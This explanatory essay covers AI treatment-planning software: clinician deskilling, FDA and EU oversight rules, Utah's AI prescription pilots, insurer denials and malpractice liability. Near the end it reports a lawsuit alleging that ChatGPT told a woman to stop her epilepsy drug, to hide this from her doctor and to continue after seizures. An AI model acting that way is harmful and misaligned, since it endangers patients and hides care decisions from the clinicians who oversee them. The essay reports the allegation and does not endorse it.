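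Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975) did withdraw the help in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, which tested a simpler version of the Leeds program. Over five months, the accuracy of doctors' own diagnoses rose from 73% to 84%. When the researchers stopped the computer's feedback, accuracy fell back towards its old level. This suggests that the doctors hadn't fully absorbed the lessons, but it isn't deskilling, because they lost only what they had gained. The Nairobi clinicians might also slip back if Penda switched AI Consult off.

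Another hospital used a similar system for 12 years. *Twelve years' experience of computer-aided diagnosis in a district general hospital* (McAdam, Brock and colleagues, 1990) reports that junior doctors' accuracy rose by 10% to 15% in the first few years and stayed up for a decade, although the staff kept changing. Most of this improvement may have come from changes a hospital could make without AI. Graham Sutton's 1989 review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, argued that much of the improvement in such studies came from structured forms for recording symptoms, and some from telling doctors how accurate they had been.

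Clinicians' own accounts are mixed. Some who used AI Consult called it a learning tool and felt it sharpened their skills. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 American clinicians, mostly in intensive and emergency care, and 45 agreed that relying too much on AI endangers patients. Only 22 had used AI in their clinical work, so many were describing a fear rather than an experience. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* reports a small set of interviews in which most participants did not fear losing their autonomy, though deskilling came up as a risk. These are all opinions rather than measurements of skill, and doctors who always have the software rarely find out how well they would do without it.

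### When a lost skill matters

Weakened skills would matter most obviously when a tool stops working. In Fortune (2025), Lynn Wu, who studies technology at the Wharton business school, points to aviation, where automation has improved performance but people still need the skills to take over when it fails.

Outages alone seem a weak reason to avoid good software. Suppose software chooses the right treatment for 90 patients in 100, doctors working alone choose it for 70, and after years of relying on the software they would manage only 60 without it. If the software is unavailable for one patient in 100, the lost skill leads to one more wrong decision per 1,000 patients, while the software prevents about 200. But all the harm from lost skill happens during outages, when ten more patients in every 100 get the wrong treatment and the hospital may already be in trouble because its computers are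 down.

Silent failures are worse, because nobody knows to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a sepsis model whose poor performance went unnoticed in routine hospital use until outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model would have rated the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A doctor's loss of skill does not always make results worse, although Medical Economics lists deskilling among the reasons why adding a doctor to accurate software can do so. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example loses skill and corrects only three of the software's ten errors instead of six, but also loses confidence and spoils only two good recommendations instead of eight. Then 91 patients in 100 get the right treatment, up from 88.

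She has nevertheless become a worse safeguard against the software's errors. If a faulty update left the software right for only 60 patients in 100, she would catch 12 of its 40 errors at her new rate of 30%, compared with 24 at her old rate of 60%. Her average results could look better for years before anyone discovered the decline.

Future software may also need skilled doctors. The Toronto radiotherapy program learned from the treatment plans of 99 earlier patients. If software had proposed every plan in a hospital's records and doctors had approved them with little scrutiny, the next program would learn mostly from the previous one, including its mistakes. New treatments have no past records to learn from. Software can sometimes learn from results instead, as with insulin, but where results take years to appear, developers will probably depend on expert judgement for longer. This requires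 only a few dozen excellent specialists, so it is a weak reason to make every doctor keep every skill.

### Skills that doctors can let go

Doctors no longer need some old skills, such as tasting urine to detect the sugar that indicates diabetes, and time spent keeping up an obsolete skill is time they could spend with patients. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns of deskilling but also describes a more hopeful path, in which a doctor's main competence shifts from memorising facts to checking and adapting what AI produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points against a general loss of ability.

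The comparison with urine tasting is limited because treatment plans are harder to verify. A laboratory can establish that a chemical test for sugar is accurate without anyone who can taste it, but often the only check on a treatment plan is the opinion of someone who could have written it. Checking is sometimes easier than planning, since a doctor can notice that a patient is allergic to the recommended drug without being able to choose a better one. But a doctor who doesn't know when penicillin alone is enough for meningitis can't tell whether software was right to add a second drug. It seems reasonable to let a skill go when people can verify the tool's work without it, as they can for dose arithmetic and probably for the insulin adjustments in Shanghai, but not yet for decisions about whether a frail patient should have surgery.

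### Safeguards

Mori told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have proposed several solutions, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps wait to give trainees AI until they have basic competence, and then monitor their skills over the years. Waiting would prevent never-skilling almost by definition, but it could also deprive trainees of a good way to learn, if the results from Orzeszko's six doctors hold up in a larger group.

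Regular practice without the tool may not prevent deskilling. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Either practice alone doesn't protect the skill, or the fall had another cause. No study here compared doctors who regularly practised without the tool with doctors who never did. Practising without the software also leads to more mistakes when the software is better than the doctors. With the invented figures above, at least 20 more of every 100 patients would get the wrong treatment if doctors treated them without the software.

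A doctor can avoid that loss by writing down her own plan before looking at the software's, and comparing the two before anyone treats the patient. Everett and colleagues tested how this order affects accuracy, but not whether it preserves skill over months or years. AI Consult uses a similar order, commenting on what the clinician has already written, and that may be one reason first drafts in Nairobi improved. To find out, Penda would have to compare AI Consult with a version that writes the plan itself. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both conditions, and for research on techniques that make doctors think before they accept advice.

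Monitoring is worth doing whether or not the other safeguards work, but it is difficult. Suppose a hospital checks 100 of a doctor's colonoscopies before introducing AI and 100 afterwards, and her true detection rate stays at 28%. Chance alone would change the measured rate by at least six points, the size of the drop in Poland, about a third of the time. The hospital would need many more examinations for each doctor, or would have to assess its doctors as a group. For treatment choices, it would also need independent specialists to judge which of the doctors' unaided plans were good, and those specialists would have to keep up their own skills.

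## Who is allowed to decide under current rules?

Hospitals can adopt most of those safeguards on their own, but the law limits which decisions they may leave to software. Few rules cover treatment planning as a whole. In the United States, federal regulators control the sale of medical software, and states control who may prescribe. Insurers can also refuse to pay for a plan that a doctor and patient have agreed on.

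### The American test for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, and software that helps doctors treat disease can count as one. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
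2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, or otherwise supports that person's decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that nobody intends the professional to rely mainly on them.

Software that meets all four conditions can go to hospitals without FDA review. In effect, the doctor's ability to check the advice replaces that review. If software fails any of the conditions, it can still be legal, but the FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

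A doctor's sign-off isn't enough to exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Radiotherapy software that plans treatment from a patient's scans is a device even if a clinician reviews every plan, because it analyses images. Software that advises patients directly is also a device.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition works. One program ranks cancer drugs for a patient and is exempt because it provides full reports of the studies it used and shows which ones best match the patient. Another ranks depression treatments but does neither, so it is a device. The exemption depends on what a doctor could look up, so the first program stays exempt even if no doctor opens the reports. That is a weakness, and Vaccaro's meta-analysis suggests that even doctors who read the reasons may gain little.

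The FDA recognises automation bias and considers it worse when a doctor has to act fast, so it doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can be exempt, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. By the same reasoning, software that told an emergency doctor whether to give the woman with chest pain an anticoagulant would probably be regulated as a device.

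### The January 2026 revision

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options generally failed the third condition. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that drafts a treatment plan, including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment, for a clinician to review, revise and finalise.

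The guidance gives examples of "clinically appropriate" but doesn't define the term, so software makers will at first have to judge for themselves what qualifies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without seeking public comment. The commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

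The change may weaken doctors' independence less than it seems. The old rule favoured lists of options, presumably because a doctor has to choose from a list. But in the sepsis experiment described earlier, doctors who saw two or three options did no better than those who saw one recommendation.

### Assessing AI as doctors are assessed

Language models are hard to fit into these rules because the same program can explain a rash and then plan treatment for a stroke. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text or images. According to the FDA's page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The comment period ended on 19 October. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a summary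 by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA's discussion paper would rate each function of a program on two scales: how far it directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Telling a patient how to change an insulin dose carries a lot of risk, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make the advice less directive. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

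The FDA drew on how physicians are trained and evaluated for its approach to testing. Examiners can't test a medical student on every possible patient, so they test a range of abilities and then watch the student work. Software would likewise first undergo standard tests of abilities such as recognising emergencies, adjusting doses for kidney function and indicating uncertainty. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomised trial.

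Under this proposal, sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, which would avoid the fault allenlimd found in o1-preview's scoring sheet.

The FDA is also considering what standard to use when a question has no single right answer. It suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice". Software that only matched the median clinician would be worse for patients whose own doctor is better than that, but much better for people who can't get an appointment.

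The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this, partly because trials before launch are expensive. Monitoring would probably catch frequent errors quickly, but it would be worse at catching harms that take years to appear.

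### Prescription renewals in Utah

Some software already does part of a prescriber's job. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to do this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

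Utah sets narrow limits on AI prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the AI may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled drugs and injections.

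The AI verifies the patient's identity and earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and checks for dangerous drug interactions. If it finds a problem or is uncertain, it refers the case to a physician.

Utah planned to reduce the doctors' role in three phases. According to Healthesystems, physicians would approve the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy received them, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that sampling would start in the second phase, at 10% of cases.

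Utah's system is still in its first phase, though news reports often call it autonomous. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. So far, Utah has tested whether doctors agree with the AI but has not let it act alone.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

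The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because the second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could only raise the figure. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9, and the second accepted about 6 of those 9. A second review of the other 91 might also have raised objections. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, though Utah has since begun an independent evaluation.

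The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no strong evidence of benefit after about three months.

Physicians thought 31% of the referrals that Doctronic's AI made for clinical reasons were unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, said it can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so would change the threshold for every later patient, so it could affect treatment more than any single doctor's approval does. Regulators should therefore review such changes at least as carefully as individual cases.

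In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the pilot began, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Utah refused. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an app from Nolla Health choose new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from eight creams and gels, but no pills. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after the app has sent them. After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

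Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time to move to the next phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would fall short. Nolla's app must also never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient must not have the drug. This rule is sensible, but 100 patients are too few to test it well. An app that misses a hard stop in one patient in 100 would still have more than a one-in-three chance of getting through the first 100 without a miss. That risk seems tolerable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be much harder to accept for anticoagulants.

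### Insulin within a doctor's limits

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, already gives treatment instructions without a clinician approving each one. The FDA cleared it for sale on 23 December 2025. According to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software applies the clinician's rule to calculate the next instruction.

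HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared platform in which patients talk to a large language model. Yet in September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two reports may differ over what counts as regulated use, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed formula determines the dose. The model therefore cannot invent a dose, but it could still misunderstand a patient who reports a glucose reading by voice.

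The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was similar enough to an earlier insulin product, and the decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The company did test whether patients and clinicians could use UpDoc safely. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* traces the idea to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin. But clearance doesn't show that patients do better with UpDoc than without it.

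The two systems leave different parts of the decision to people:

| Part of the decision | Doctronic, first phase | Doctronic, planned last phase | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the drug | Original prescriber | Original prescriber | Clinician |
| Setting the limits | Company and state | Company and state | Clinician, for each patient |
| Questioning the patient | Software | Software | Software |
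| Deciding this time | Software recommends, physician approves | Software | Software, by the clinician's rule |
| Checking afterwards | Company reports to the state each month | Physicians check a sample | Clinician can follow the patient's data |

UpDoc acts with less day-to-day supervision, but a clinician who knows the patient has set its limits. In Doctronic's last phase, nobody would set limits for each patient, and the original prescriber might not know that the AI had renewed the drug.

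### Oversight in Europe, and outright bans

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Most software that recommends treatment will count as high-risk, because EU law already requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override that output, and stop the system. Another article requires hospitals and other users to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

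The EU AI Act's human oversight duties do not require a doctor to approve each treatment. A hospital could probably comply by having a trained clinician monitor an insulin-dosing program and stop it when necessary. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. The duties do not yet bind makers of medical software under either date.

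Other governments require a clinician to decide. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that the law firm Hooper Lundy describes as one of the first to explicitly prohibit AI in mental health and therapeutic decision-making. Licensed therapists may still use AI for support, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. China's 2022 rules on online medical care forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, so Nolla's app would be illegal there however accurate it was.

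### When an insurer says no

A doctor and patient may agree on a plan but be unable to carry it out, because many insurers require prior approval, meaning they decide whether to pay before treatment begins. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, has traditionally required it for few services. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as keyhole surgery for knee arthritis.

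The agency that runs Medicare has said that licensed clinicians, not software, will make any decision to refuse a request. But it pays the companies that employ these clinicians a share of the money saved by preventing unnecessary care, so the companies earn more when refusals rise. Requiring a clinician to make the final decision doesn't remove that incentive.

Some states have similar rules for private insurers. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws like these don't govern traditional Medicare.

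Under these rules, software may approve a request alone but may not refuse one. In Utah's first phase, by contrast, the AI can decline to renew a drug, but a physician must approve each renewal. Both arrangements require a person to make the decision where a mistake seems most likely to hurt the patient. But the decisions left to software can also hurt patients, who may have an unnecessary operation or run out of blood pressure tablets.

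### Does a sign-off secure a real review?

A rule that a clinician must decide achieves little if the clinician has no time to think. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged the requests, and doctors signed the denials in batches, without enough time to read each patient's file.

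The doctors who review Doctronic's renewals seem to read them, since they questioned 9% of the AI's recommendations. That may be hard to keep up as the number of renewals grows. Medical Economics reports that patients pay $4 per renewal, which the company says covers identity checks and medical records. If a careful review took three minutes, a physician could do 20 an hour, and the fees would total only $80, even if the physician received all of it. A company that has to pay for such reviews will want to make them faster or stop doing them.

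The FDA excludes urgent decisions from its exemption because doctors have too little time to review the software's reasons. The exemption still applies to routine decisions, though a general practitioner with 40 recommendations to approve in a morning may have just as little time to review each one. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum review time either.

Regulators could test reviewers by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to their queues, keeping those recommendations from reaching patients, and counting how many the reviewers caught. If a reviewer caught 3 of 20, their sign-off would provide little protection, however many correct recommendations they approved.

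A doctor's name on a prescription may soon be weaker evidence that the doctor has reviewed it. Utah has agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that Doctronic's AI has authorised. In the later phases, many prescriptions will therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never read them. Utah also requires Nolla to mark its prescriptions as started by AI, so pharmacists will know that the doctor's name on them doesn't prove a doctor checked them.

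## Who is held responsible when a treatment plan does harm?

Utah's promise not to discipline doctors named on AI-authorised renewals doesn't settle who should compensate a patient harmed by such a renewal. In the United States, that usually depends on negligence law. The patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell short of it and injured her as a result. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, describe the standard of care as what a competent doctor in the same specialty would provide with the resources available. Each side's expert witnesses tell the court what that care would have been, mostly by describing what doctors usually do.

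### One patient and one dose

Price and colleagues give the example of a woman with ovarian cancer. They assume that the usual treatment is 15 mg of the drug bevacizumab per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, or 900 mg if she weighs 60 kg. Suppose software recommends either this dose or an unusual one, only one of the two is right for her, and the doctor gives one of them. The table is based on their analysis, and its last column shows what could change if following AI became accepted practice.

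| Software recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor's legal risk now | If following AI became standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Right | Follows it | Not harmed | None | None |
| Usual dose | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | High | High |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | Low | Low |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Not harmed | None | None |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows it | Not harmed | None | None |
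| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects it | Harmed | Low | Could rise |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows it | Harmed | High | Could fall |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects it | Not harmed | None | None |

Under current law, a doctor's legal risk is high only when she gives the unusual dose and it harms the patient. She can avoid nearly all of that risk by giving everyone the usual dose, whatever the software recommends. Suppose it recommends the unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who follows it gives 20 patients the wrong dose and could lose 20 lawsuits, while a doctor who ignores it gives 80 patients the wrong dose and would probably win every case.

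Few doctors probably think about lawsuits each time they choose a dose. In a 2024 AMA survey reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*, 1.8% of US doctors said they had been sued in the past year, and 28.7% said they had been sued at some point in their careers. But hospitals and insurers write their policies with lawsuits in mind, so even doctors who never think about being sued can face pressure to provide usual care.

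The standard can change, because it depends on what competent doctors do. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, expect courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting its advice. One reason is that US courts generally protect a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, even after most colleagues have changed their practice. For a while, doctors might therefore avoid liability whether they followed good software or kept to the older practice. Following AI would still not excuse a treatment that no competent doctor would give, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman's mild nausea.

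In 2019, the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau warned that if courts began to punish doctors for rejecting AI, doctors might defer to it until they lost the skill to notice when it was wrong.

### What mock jurors think

In the US, jurors decide the negligence cases that go to trial, and their judgements may differ from those in the table. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 with a sample of American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. The software recommended either the usual 900 mg or 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analysed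 1,356 answers, after excluding about a third of participants for failing comprehension checks.

Participants rated the doctor who accepted advice to give the usual dose as the most reasonable, with an average of 5.77, and the doctor who rejected that advice as the least reasonable, with 3.87. Both results fit the table. But they gave a somewhat higher average rating to the doctor who harmed a patient by following a computer's advice to give 4,500 mg, five times the usual dose (5.09), than to the doctor who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose (4.55). According to the table, giving the usual dose should have protected the second doctor.

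Hindsight may explain part of this. Every story ended in harm, so whenever a doctor rejected the software's advice, that advice had been good. Real jurors have the same problem, because when a doctor rightly overrules bad software, no patient is injured and no one sues.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in 2023. Rejecting advice to give the usual dose lowered the doctor's rating by 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original experiment. Her rating did not differ meaningfully between accepting and rejecting advice to give the unusual dose. The researchers also surveyed 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. They rated accepting the software's advice at about 6 out of 7 for either dose,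 and rejecting it at 5.79 when it recommended the unusual dose and 5.31 when it recommended the usual one. If court experts think the same way, German doctors have less to fear from following unusual advice than the table suggests. However, both studies used one story about one cancer drug, and participants did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case with other jurors.

Other experiments concern radiologists, whose job is diagnosis but who face a similar risk when they disagree with software. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people mock malpractice cases (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused permanent damage. When AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient (Bettelheim, *Doctors who disagree with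 AI could face legal jeopardy*, 2026). In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, participants were easier on the radiologist if the AI had missed the problem too.

Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. They were right to consider this. If only 10 of every 100 scans that the software flags show a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually correct, but a juror can't tell that from one disastrous case. Bernstein fears that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more scans. They would then correct fewer of the software's errors for fear of rejecting good advice.

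His team's next experiment, in 2026, assigned nearly 300 mock jurors to two groups, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice. His mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions of the case. Careful work deserves some credit, but a hospital could add a second review mainly to impress jurors. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second review would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the problem.

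### Lawsuits so far

Courts have issued very few rulings on harm from medical AI. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using invented ones. According to an article quoted on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, rulings are rare because the technology is new and few injury claims of any kind end in a written opinion. Many malpractice claims settle before trial.

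One of the closest rulings, the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, concerns software that applied fixed protocols. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of an inherited heart defect. Staff sent his results to HeartWise, whose software labelled each one normal or abnormal, and the report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner gave him a clean bill of health. He died weeks later of a different inherited heart condition.

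In the HeartWise case, the court ruled for the developer on negligence, partly because interpreting the results was the clinic's job. But it revived a fraud claim against the developer over how it had described its program, and negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors. It sent these claims back to the lower court without deciding whether anyone was at fault. Bettelheim (2026) covers only part of this ruling in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writing that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

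A cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow blamed the clinic, not HeartWise. He said the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have used it on a man of 29. Choosing which patients to use software on is a medical decision, and a doctor can get it wrong even if the software works as its maker promised.

Newer lawsuits involve chatbots rather than doctors. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI for negligence and practising medicine without authority. He alleges that ChatGPT told him his symptoms were "not something dangerous" before he was hospitalised with a pulmonary embolism. Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* describes the case as reportedly the first of its kind. OpenAI replied that it doesn't intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment.

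In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following a treatment plan from ChatGPT to stop taking her epilepsy drug. They say it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to keep following it even after she had seizures, according to the Israeli site ynet's *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor", 2026). Neither complaint proves what happened. But US courts have mostly hesitated to treat medical software as a defective product because a doctor makes the decision, and that reason doesn't apply when the patient uses the software directly.

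### Blame and control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns its behaviour from data, its maker can't predict everything it will do and its user can't fully control it, so perhaps nobody controls the outcome enough to deserve blame. Suppose software recommends a fatal dose. Its developers never met the patient, the doctor couldn't tell why it recommended that dose, and the hospital only bought the program.

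It may be impossible to foresee a particular mistake, but everyone involved can foresee that there will be mistakes, and people choose how much testing to do beforehand. This narrows the gap in responsibility. If developers train software mostly on data from white patients and sell it for everyone without a warning, we can blame them for that decision without knowing which patient it will harm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, that people will blame someone who doesn't deserve it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could not control, which protects the system's reputation. Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or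 regulators. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* also expected doctors to be blamed, saying that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

Whether that is fair to a doctor who only signs off depends on what she could have done. The AMA's October 2026 guidance on AI sensibly assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Suppose a doctor approves penicillin for a patient whose record clearly shows a severe penicillin allergy. She had the authority to refuse and could have found the problem in seconds, so it is fair to blame her. If the software instead relied on an outdated blood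 test without showing which test it had used, she had the same authority but no realistic way to prevent the harm.

Workload also affects who is to blame. If a hospital gives a doctor 40 plans to approve in four hours and a proper review takes ten minutes, she can review only 24. The hospital has in effect decided that 16 patients will go without a proper review, and it should bear most of the blame if one of them gets the wrong drug. The doctor still deserves some blame, because she signed a plan she knew she hadn't checked and the patient relied on her signature. A senior doctor who could have refused the workload deserves more blame than a trainee who would have lost her job for refusing.

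Negligence law should already protect a doctor who misses an error that most competent colleagues would also have missed. The experiments suggest that jurors who know the outcome may not give her that protection. If jurors do protect her, either someone else has to compensate the patient or the patient bears the whole cost.

### Who should pay?

In November 2026, the AMA, which represents doctors, called for laws to protect them from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It wants to hold vendors responsible, along with hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. The policy would also protect doctors who decline to follow AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. A doctor protected whether she accepted or rejected the advice would have little legal reason to think hard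 about it. Protection limited to errors she couldn't reasonably have caught seems fairer. It would change negligence law little, but it could spare her a trial.

One clear advantage of holding the software's maker liable is that the maker can correct an error for every hospital at once. Under strict product liability, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. But defects are hard to define. If software chooses the right treatment for 98 patients in 100 and doctors choose it for 90, a court might reasonably find that the software was not defective, and the two patients it harmed would receive no compensation.

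Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided hospitals can get the information they need. They point out that the same software can perform very differently between places. A hospital can test the software on its own patients, and the hospital also decides how long doctors have to review each plan.

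Making hospitals pay for all injuries involving AI, but not for all other injuries, could keep good software out of use. Suppose treatment mistakes injure 100 patients a year, and the hospital pays for 40 of them while doctors' own insurance pays for the rest. New software would reduce the injuries to 70. If the hospital has to pay for all 70 once it adopts the software, it will pay for 70 injuries instead of 40, and it may refuse a tool that would spare 30 patients. If it has to pay for every injury with or without the software, adopting it reduces the number it pays for from 100 to 70.

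No-fault compensation would pay injured patients without first deciding whether anyone was to blame. Price and colleagues mention the American scheme for vaccine injuries as a model. It would help patients harmed by software that is right 98% of the time. But someone would still have to show that the treatment caused the injury, which is difficult when a cancer patient might have got worse anyway. Contributions to the fund should depend on each product's record, because careless makers would have little reason to improve if every maker paid the same.

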